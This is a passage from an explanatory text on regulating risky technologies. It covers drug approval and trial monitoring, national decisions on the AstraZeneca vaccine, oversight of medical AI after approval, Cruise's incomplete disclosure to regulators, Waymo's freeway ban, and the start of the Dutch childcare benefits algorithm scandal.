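Kelsey's refusal did not protect everyone, because Richardson-Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research. About 20,000 patients took them. The FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

Congress responded in October 1962 by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which had begun as a senator's attempt to lower drug prices. Before selling a drug, manufacturers now had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it was effective as well as safe. They also had to obtain informed consent from the people in those studies and report serious side effects after the drug went on sale. A company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not replied in time.

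The effectiveness rule matters because a regulator cannot weigh a drug's benefits against its harms if nobody has measured the benefits. The rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep, and Kelsey kept it off the market under the old law. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes a later review of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which meant that patients had been accepting the side effects of those drugs without benefit.

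### Who has to prove what

A new drug now passes through several stages, and the burden of proof changes along the way.

| Stage | What happens | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | The company tests the drug on cells and animals and sends the FDA its results and trial plan | The company must show that a trial is reasonably safe, but it may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects |
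| Phases 1 and 2 | Up to 100 volunteers try different doses, then up to several hundred patients take the drug | The company must report serious unexpected reactions, and the FDA needs grounds to halt the trial |
| Phase 3 | Researchers randomly assign several hundred to 3,000 patients to the drug or a comparison | The same rules apply while the company gathers its main evidence |
| Application for approval | FDA staff review the data, sometimes with outside advisers | The company must prove that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
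| After approval | Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects | The FDA needs evidence to restrict the drug or withdraw its approval |

Uncertain evidence is enough to keep a new drug off the market, but not to remove one that has already been approved. This makes the approval decision unusually important, so the FDA has traditionally wanted two successful phase 3 trials. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance in two. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with supporting evidence.

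Trials of a few thousand people cannot rule out rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

### The committee that can see the results early

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes cannot influence the results. But blinding also means that the doctors running the trial may not notice if the drug is killing people.

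Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial. A separate statistician prepares the committee's tables, which compare deaths and other serious events in each group. The committee discusses recruitment and data quality with the company, then asks the company's representatives to leave before looking at the comparison. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. If the trial continues, the committee usually tells the company nothing more, because even a hint about the results could affect how the company's staff behave.

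Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and stops as soon as the result passes the usual 5% test, that chance is about 14%. One common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the start. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, a committee planning five checks would stop at the first only if a difference that large had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of arising by luck. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug appears harmful, because continuing could injure the patients in the trial.

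These committees are only partly independent. The company normally appoints and pays the members, and it makes the final decision about stopping, although it would struggle to justify ignoring a warning. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency research, so companies usually decide whether a trial needs one. Still, the committee can see evidence of harm before the company does, which few overseers of other technologies can do.

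### Vioxx and the limits of approval

Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999, was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Its maker, Merck, tested this advantage in a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen.

By November 1999, 79 patients taking Vioxx and 41 taking naproxen in a clinical trial had died or developed serious heart problems, according to a timeline later published by NPR. The trial's monitoring committee let it continue but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart data. The final results, in 2000, showed that patients taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than those taking naproxen but about five times as many heart attacks.

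Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would make Vioxx look bad by comparison. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not test this. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. The published article also left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Its authors said these had happened after a cut-off date, but the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised the omission in 2005.

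The FDA could not simply order Merck to change the label. They negotiated until April 2002, when Merck added information about the heart risk, and millions of people kept taking the drug.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people taking Vioxx and 26 taking the placebo. The trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

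Estimates of the harm vary widely. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, first used patient records to compare Vioxx with a rival drug, and estimated about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He later used the higher risks found in Merck's own trials to estimate 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Nobody can identify most of these patients, because their heart attacks looked like any other heart attacks.

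Regulators could have acted sooner on Vioxx. Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Bern combined the trials completed by the end of 2000 and found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack. No single trial had convinced Merck or the FDA to act, and nobody with authority over the drug had insisted on combining the results.

Graham told the Senate in 2004 that the FDA office that approved new drugs also decided what to do when they proved dangerous. Its staff had to admit their own mistakes to correct them. American aviation avoids this conflict by keeping the NTSB separate from the FAA.

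Congress left both jobs with the FDA but strengthened its powers in 2007. The agency can now require a company to run new safety studies, order changes to a label and restrict how doctors use a risky drug. The law also led to Sentinel, a network for searching insurance and medical records for signs of harm. These searches do not depend on a doctor suspecting the drug, so they might have detected the problem with Vioxx earlier. But patients who take a drug often differ from those who do not, so records alone may not show whether the drug caused a difference in their health.

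### The cost of waiting

A strict approval system can also kill people by delaying drugs that would have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that annual introductions of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from it. His critics replied that a law against ineffective drugs should reduce the number of new drugs, and that introductions had also fallen in Britain, though by less.

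William Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied the "drug lag" between Britain and the United States, estimated that a heart drug called practolol could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also caused severe eye damage, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type had the benefit without that side effect, so the case supports both Wardell's concern about delay and the regulators' caution.

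Regulators have a personal reason to be too cautious. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a well-deserved medal for keeping a harmful drug off the market. If she had delayed a good drug, the patients who died waiting for it would probably never have known who delayed it.

Patients with AIDS drew attention to the harm caused by delay when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency began approving some drugs on early indications of benefit, on condition that companies confirm the benefit later. That year, Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

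That is a strong argument for more reviewers but a weaker one for lower standards, since the fees mainly shortened the time that finished applications spent waiting. Speed also has risks, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before the new deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Industry fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs, which makes the agency less independent of the companies it oversees.

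### Three countries and one vaccine

In March 2021, European regulators had only days to weigh the possible harm from AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine against the harm of leaving people exposed to the disease for longer. A few people who had received the vaccine had developed dangerous blood clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The vaccine's trials had been far too small to find a side effect this rare.

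Denmark paused its use of the vaccine on 11 March. The Danish Health Authority (2021) said it was too early to know whether the vaccine had caused the clots and promised to review the decision within two weeks. It then extended the pause while researchers examined Danish and Norwegian health records. On 14 April it dropped the vaccine from the national programme.

The Danish Health Authority's announcement, *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021), gave both sides of the argument. The authority agreed with the European regulator that the vaccine's benefits generally outweighed its risks. But Denmark had the epidemic under control, had other vaccines and had already vaccinated many older people. The authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, said that in a severe outbreak, "I would not hesitate to use the vaccine". The decision delayed the programme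 by about three weeks, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine*.

Norway also paused the vaccine on 11 March. Doctors had reported five cases of severe clotting, three of them fatal, after about 134,000 injections, according to Medical Xpress (2021). In April the Norwegian Institute of Public Health recommended dropping the vaccine. It calculated that younger people in particular were more likely to die from the vaccine than from COVID-19, because so few Norwegians were dying of the disease. It expected dropping the vaccine to cause a delay of about two weeks.

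Before deciding whether to accept the advice, the Norwegian government appointed an expert committee, which also recommended dropping the vaccine. The government did so in May and published the news in eight other languages, including Somali, Polish and Urdu. The committee had disagreed over whether people should be able to choose a similar vaccine made by Johnson & Johnson. Four members wanted to offer such vaccines to anyone willing to take them, Science Norway reported. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *The AstraZeneca vaccine will be removed from the COVID-19 vaccination programme* (2021), the government agreed with them on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine but would not offer AstraZeneca's even to volunteers.

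Norway also planned to pass its unused AstraZeneca doses to countries with more infections. The same vaccine can be a good choice where many people catch the disease even if it is a bad one where few do, provided that the recipients are also told about the clots. The plan could still look like giving others a product too dangerous for Norwegians.

Britain kept using the vaccine, which was central to its programme. On 7 April its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2021), reported 79 cases of the unusual clots, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. That was roughly 1 case per 250,000 doses, compared with 1 per 27,000 in Norway. Norway's figure is based on only five cases, and the two countries had vaccinated different age groups.

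The MHRA did not restrict the vaccine by age, but a separate advisory committee, the JCVI (2021), advised offering adults under 30 an alternative where possible. The advice came with a chart by University of Cambridge researchers. For every 100,000 people in their twenties with a low risk of infection, vaccination would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Full Fact's *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* points out that these figures leave out other benefits, such as avoiding long COVID. In May, Britain extended the advice to everyone under 40.

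Ministers were less precise. Williams reported in *Why is the UK offering under-30s an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine?* that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said the vaccine was "safe at all ages" and called the new advice "an abundance of caution". The chart showed that a healthy 25-year-old had a real reason to prefer a different vaccine, so his reassurance was misleading for people in that position. The MHRA's chief executive later said, more accurately, that the benefits and risks for younger people were ["more finely balanced"](MHRA).

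The effect of these choices on trust is hard to determine. In Denmark, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) compares answers from the same people in February and in the second half of March, after the pause. Among those not yet offered a vaccine, the share willing to accept one went from 89.3% to 89.2%. Respondents rated the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine at 5.35 out of 10 and Pfizer's at 8.26. Danes apparently lost confidence in one product without turning against vaccination. But trust in institutions is unusually high in Denmark, and the survey ended before the authority dropped the vaccine.

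Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic reported in April 2026 that the vaccination programme had saved many lives. It also found that distrust of authority had contributed to unequal uptake, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report*. The inquiry did not isolate the effect of the messages about clots. It called for reform of the payments to people seriously injured by vaccines, according to the law firm Leigh Day's *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026). People who accept a small risk partly to protect others have a fair claim to help if they are injured.

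### Experiments on candour

National comparisons cannot separate the effect of a message from other differences between countries. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the messages directly in experiments on more than 13,000 people. About half were American and half Danish, in samples chosen to represent each population. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

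Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine. Others read specific information about its features, which could be positive, neutral or negative. The researchers compared the groups' willingness to be vaccinated, their trust in the health authorities and their belief in conspiracy theories.

| Message | Willingness to be vaccinated | Trust in health authorities |
|---|---|---|
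| Open, with positive or neutral facts | Supported | Open communication in general strengthened it |
| Open, with negative facts | Fell | Rose |
| Vague and reassuring | Did not rise | Fell, while belief in conspiracy theories rose |

Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks therefore immediately lowered acceptance, which is unsurprising because learning that a vaccine works less well or has more side effects is a reason to hesitate. The more useful finding for a health authority is that vague messages did not avoid this drop. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* says that vague messages reduced acceptance, whereas the paper's abstract says only that they did not increase it.

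Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, attributes the difference to the kind of doubt each message creates. Someone who hesitates because of a stated side effect has a specific concern, which a doctor can address by comparing the risk of the side effect with the risk of the disease. A vague message may lead people to suspect that the authorities are hiding something, and further reassurance from them may only add to the suspicion.

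Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the experiments are good evidence that the messages caused the differences in the answers. They are weaker evidence about what happens later. Petersen argues that openness builds the trust needed for the next vaccination campaign, but the experiments did not follow participants into a later campaign. They also measured intentions instead of vaccinations, and participants read one message without the headlines, family arguments and rival experts that accompany a real announcement.

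An experiment in December 2020 came closer to testing the effect over time. Stedtnitz et al. told 2,165 people about a hypothetical vaccine, giving some a range for its safety and effectiveness instead of a single figure. The range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. When the researchers then said that the results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had seen a single figure. However, participants received the bad news later in the same study, not after months of public debate.

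Some people who distrusted vaccines also complained about how officials had communicated. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 265 of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of these 265 said that key information was missing. People may not know what changed their minds, so these answers support the experiments' conclusion but don't prove it.

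An authority misinforms people when it exaggerates doubt, just as it does when it hides doubt, so candour does not require stressing uncertainty whenever possible. In 2025 the CDC, the main US public health agency, changed its website from saying that vaccines do not cause autism to saying that a link could not be ruled out, although the evidence against a link is strong. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the page. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to have them.

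A regulator that must also protect public confidence may find it hard to be accurate. The MHRA's stated aims include both patient safety and maintaining public trust, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023). The two conflict in the short term when the honest message is that a product has harmed people. The experiments suggest that the regulator should give that message anyway, explain why most people still benefit, and accept some loss of uptake.

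### Medical software that changes after approval

A pill keeps the same formula after approval, but developers of medical AI often want to retrain their software on new data. Requiring a new application for every update might leave hospitals using worse software for months, but if no update needed one, the software in use would soon differ from the version the FDA approved.

The FDA's answer is a predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its original application for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives its current advice. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues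 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

The hospital's hypothetical triage software, which missed 26 urgent cases, 8 of them among patients who needed an interpreter, shows how this could work. The plan might let the company retrain the software on records from more hospitals, as long as the error rate does not rise in either language group. If a new version missed only 20 cases, but 10 of them were among patients who needed an interpreter, the company could not release it under the plan, even though it would be better overall.

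A difference between 8 and 10 cases could easily be due to chance, so the plan should also specify the number of patients in the test. Otherwise the company could run a small test and dismiss a bad result as chance. If the company wanted to use the software on children, it would probably need a new application, because the FDA had reviewed it only for adults.

The FDA delegates part of its work by approving the test in advance and letting the company judge its own results. Setting a written limit beforehand makes this safer. If MCAS had had such a limit, Boeing's decision to strengthen the software would clearly have required another review. But the regulator still depends on the company to recognise and report a change that goes beyond the plan. The method also needs a defined use to test against, which is harder to specify for a general-purpose AI model before its release.

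There is little evidence about what happens after release. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one.

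That gap suggests that testing before sale helps, but the devices differed in other ways. Software built into equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, their estimates were too uncertain to show that clinical evidence had any effect.

Their data also show a weakness in monitoring. They searched the FDA's database of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalls. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some reports, but companies evidently corrected many problems that had not appeared in public reports.

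*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of adverse events and recalls for AI devices than for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to notice. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped working, but a program that misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients produces no obvious event to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's database can capture such problems.

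A hospital could find errors by regularly comparing the software's output with what later happened to its patients. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft FDA guidance from 2025 says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", but such guidance is not binding. Monitoring matters even when the software stays the same, because a hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat different patients. A change control plan covers only the changes the manufacturer makes.

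## Driverless taxis in California

A driverless car's collisions are hard to overlook, unlike the errors of medical software, so outsiders can compare the car's record with that of human drivers. They can make such a comparison for few other uses of AI.

Two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same regulators. Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, lost its permits in October 2023 and never resumed its driverless service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates in 15 American cities. One explanation is that Cruise hid part of an accident from its regulators while Waymo published its safety data, so honesty mattered more than the number of crashes.

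### Who regulates a driverless taxi

A company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may use public roads, first for testing with a human at the wheel, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing companies, decides whether the cars may carry passengers and charge them.

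The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it does not license driving software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of a product's development, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration gets involved early. The study calls for manufacturers to show that such systems are safe before they are widely used.

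Cities run the streets and emergency services but cannot refuse a permit for driverless taxis. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected. Its fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

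### What Cruise showed its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise did next. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. But senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

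| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video, over a poor connection, and a copy within hours | Nothing at the meeting |
| DMV and highway patrol | Probably the same video, over a poor connection; the DMV says its version ended when the car first stopped | Nothing at the meeting |
| City transport, police and fire agencies | The full video, played several times without interruption | Confirmed it when officials asked |
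| CPUC | No video until 19 October, though Cruise says it offered one by phone | Nothing in the first phone call |
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | Nothing |

The city agencies, which had the least power over Cruise's permits, got the clearest account because a fire official noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. One Cruise employee told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

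The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said in its order that the car's response to a pedestrian under it was dangerous, and that Cruise's silence had made the danger harder to judge. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change their software.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. But the firm was working for the companies under investigation and interviewed none of the regulators. It also could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, written for NHTSA, had left out the dragging. That admission is hard to reconcile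 with an explanation based on bad internet connections and poor judgement.

The fines were small. The CPUC imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. It also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise paid another $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors. Cruise also paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement.

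Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers'

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, though no law requires it to. In September 2026 it reported 271 million such miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*; Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that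 human drivers would have had about 1,025.

The company chose that comparison, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's record from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The two groups report crashes differently. Driverless car companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

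The researchers began with 977 incidents involving several companies. They removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver.

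| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The researchers put the overall difference at between 60% and 75%, which chance alone is very unlikely to explain. The result for Austin rests on very few crashes. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Nobody died in a driverless Waymo crash during the study, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so the absence of deaths proves little.

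The study has other limits. Judging which crashes people would have reported is subjective, and the researchers had to take Waymo's mileage on trust. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo had not yet run without a human driver.

### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

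Waymo later began driving on freeways in five areas, and its cars repeatedly entered lanes closed for roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. A recall is a formal notice of a vehicle safety defect and its remedy. For driverless cars the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars don't need to return to a garage.

After the June recall, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A driver also filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

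The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the decision six days later, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. This was the company's second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

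Later in November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other dealt with cars that moved when a police officer directing traffic had signalled them to stay stopped. Waymo still had no fix for that fault on 30 November. The state's ban and the company's pause applied only to freeways, although officers also direct traffic by hand on city streets.

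Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, had argued in July that driverless cars "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is sound advice for measuring crash rates, but crash counts leave out near misses, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the company's record. The DMV was right to act before a car hit a construction worker, unlike the FAA, which failed to act before the Potomac collision.

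### Whether disclosure decided the two outcomes

The DMV gave Cruise's silence as a reason for the suspension. Waymo has had serious incidents without a comparable dispute. One of its cars hit a nine-year-old near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and the company said it contacted NHTSA the same day. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but Waymo kept its permits.

Cruise might still have lost its permits even if it had described everything on 3 October, because the DMV's order treated the car's behaviour as a separate reason for suspending them. The freeway ban shows that the DMV will also restrict a company when nobody is hurt and the DMV has not publicly accused it of concealment.

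Cruise's accident rate may have mattered more than the usual account suggests. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it had not published suitable mileage data, but they counted 41 crashes of its driverless cars that were serious enough to report. Cruise said its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. That is roughly eight crashes per million miles, compared with 1.56 for Waymo and 2.40 for human drivers in San Francisco, where most of the Cruise crashes happened.

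This is only a rough estimate. The mileage is a round number from the company, and the researchers thought the Cruise car was, or might have been, mainly responsible for just 9 of the 41 crashes. Shortly before the accident, Cruise had also published a much more favourable figure of 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Still, nobody knows whether the two companies were equally safe and differed only in their honesty, partly because Cruise did not publish its mileage.

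The faults also differed in where they could occur. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes was largely confined to freeways, so the DMV could remove the cars from those roads and leave the rest of the service running. A Cruise car could have trapped a pedestrian on any street. A partial restriction works only if the regulator can believe what the company discloses about the fault.

Waymo also had more time. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and was soon exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai. Waymo's freeway problems suggest that expansion into unfamiliar conditions is risky even for the more experienced company.

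Funding probably determined whether Cruise could recover. The suspension was not permanent, and Cruise was testing cars with human drivers again in 2024. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December, two months after Waymo had raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and other investors. Disclosure helps explain why Cruise lost its permits so quickly, but it explains much less about why Waymo survived and Cruise did not.

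### What happened to public trust

Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise accident reduced public confidence, as did a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. National polling does not show a clear fall in confidence after the Cruise accident. In annual surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the accident. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% in 2025, when only 13% said they would trust such a car.

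In San Francisco, where people see the cars every day, support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group friendly to the technology industry. Familiarity may explain the rise, but so may Cruise's disappearance. Both sets of polls predate the freeway ban.

### What cities and emergency services could change

Driverless taxis in San Francisco have caused problems that don't appear in crash statistics, such as blocking streets that fire engines may need. During a large power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked streets until the company suspended its service.

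A bill that would have given California cities power over driverless taxis failed in 2024. A law in force since July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV. Emergency services can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area.

Cities can bargain with driverless taxi companies over access to city-owned property. San Francisco owns its international airport, and in 2025 it allowed Waymo in by stages, starting with tests with a human at the wheel. In return for such access, a city could ask for reports of blocked fire engines and ignored police signals. It could also send companies live information about road closures, although a car should still obey an officer at a roadblock that isn't on any map.

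The DMV could require companies to send the complete video and data from a serious accident to state, federal and city agencies at the same time, so that one agency can notice what another has missed.

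## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Sharing evidence among several agencies helps only if one of them acts on it. In the Netherlands, caseworkers, government lawyers, judges, two watchdogs and parliament all had a chance to stop the tax authority from wrongly pursuing parents for benefit fraud, but for years none of them did. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, many of whom had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

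The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays in advance and checks claims later. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this leaves room for abuse. Politicians had wanted a tougher line on fraud since 2011. The pressure grew when it emerged that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

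### What the risk model did

From 2013 the benefits office used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. The state secretary for finance told parliament that the model used dozens of indicators to estimate whether an application might contain a problem (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2020). The model did not stop anyone's payments or decide that anyone had committed fraud.

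One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreign applicant with other risk indicators was more likely to be checked than a Dutch applicant with the same ones. Officials had added nationality because of what earlier checks had found. That reasoning can be circular, because inspectors who check foreigners more often will also find more of their mistakes. The office used the indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, according to Tweede Kamer (2021). The indicator was also unnecessary, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the office could have checked directly.

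The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, but staff discriminated against them. When officials investigated organised fraud, they routinely looked up applicants' nationalities, and in two cases they requested data on everyone with a particular nationality. In May 2018 the office still had more than 1.4 million people on file as dual nationals, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), although it should have stopped keeping this information in 2014.

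In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International calls this racial profiling. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality but not by race, because the office had not set out to distinguish people by ethnicity. Amnesty objects that nationality can stand in for ethnicity whatever the officials intended. That is a good reason to assess such a model by its results as well as its purpose.

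The model helps explain who was checked, but a check could ruin a family because of the law and the way officials applied it. Many victims also came under suspicion without the model, because a fraud team set up in 2013 investigated whole childcare agencies and the parents who used them. A fairer law would have made the bills much smaller, although the selection would still have been discriminatory. Making only the model fairer would have spread the same harm over different families.

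### One family's case

A hypothetical mother has Moroccan nationality and a valid residence permit. Her childcare costs €12,000 a year; the benefit covers €10,000 and she pays €2,000. In 2016 the model selects her application for a check.

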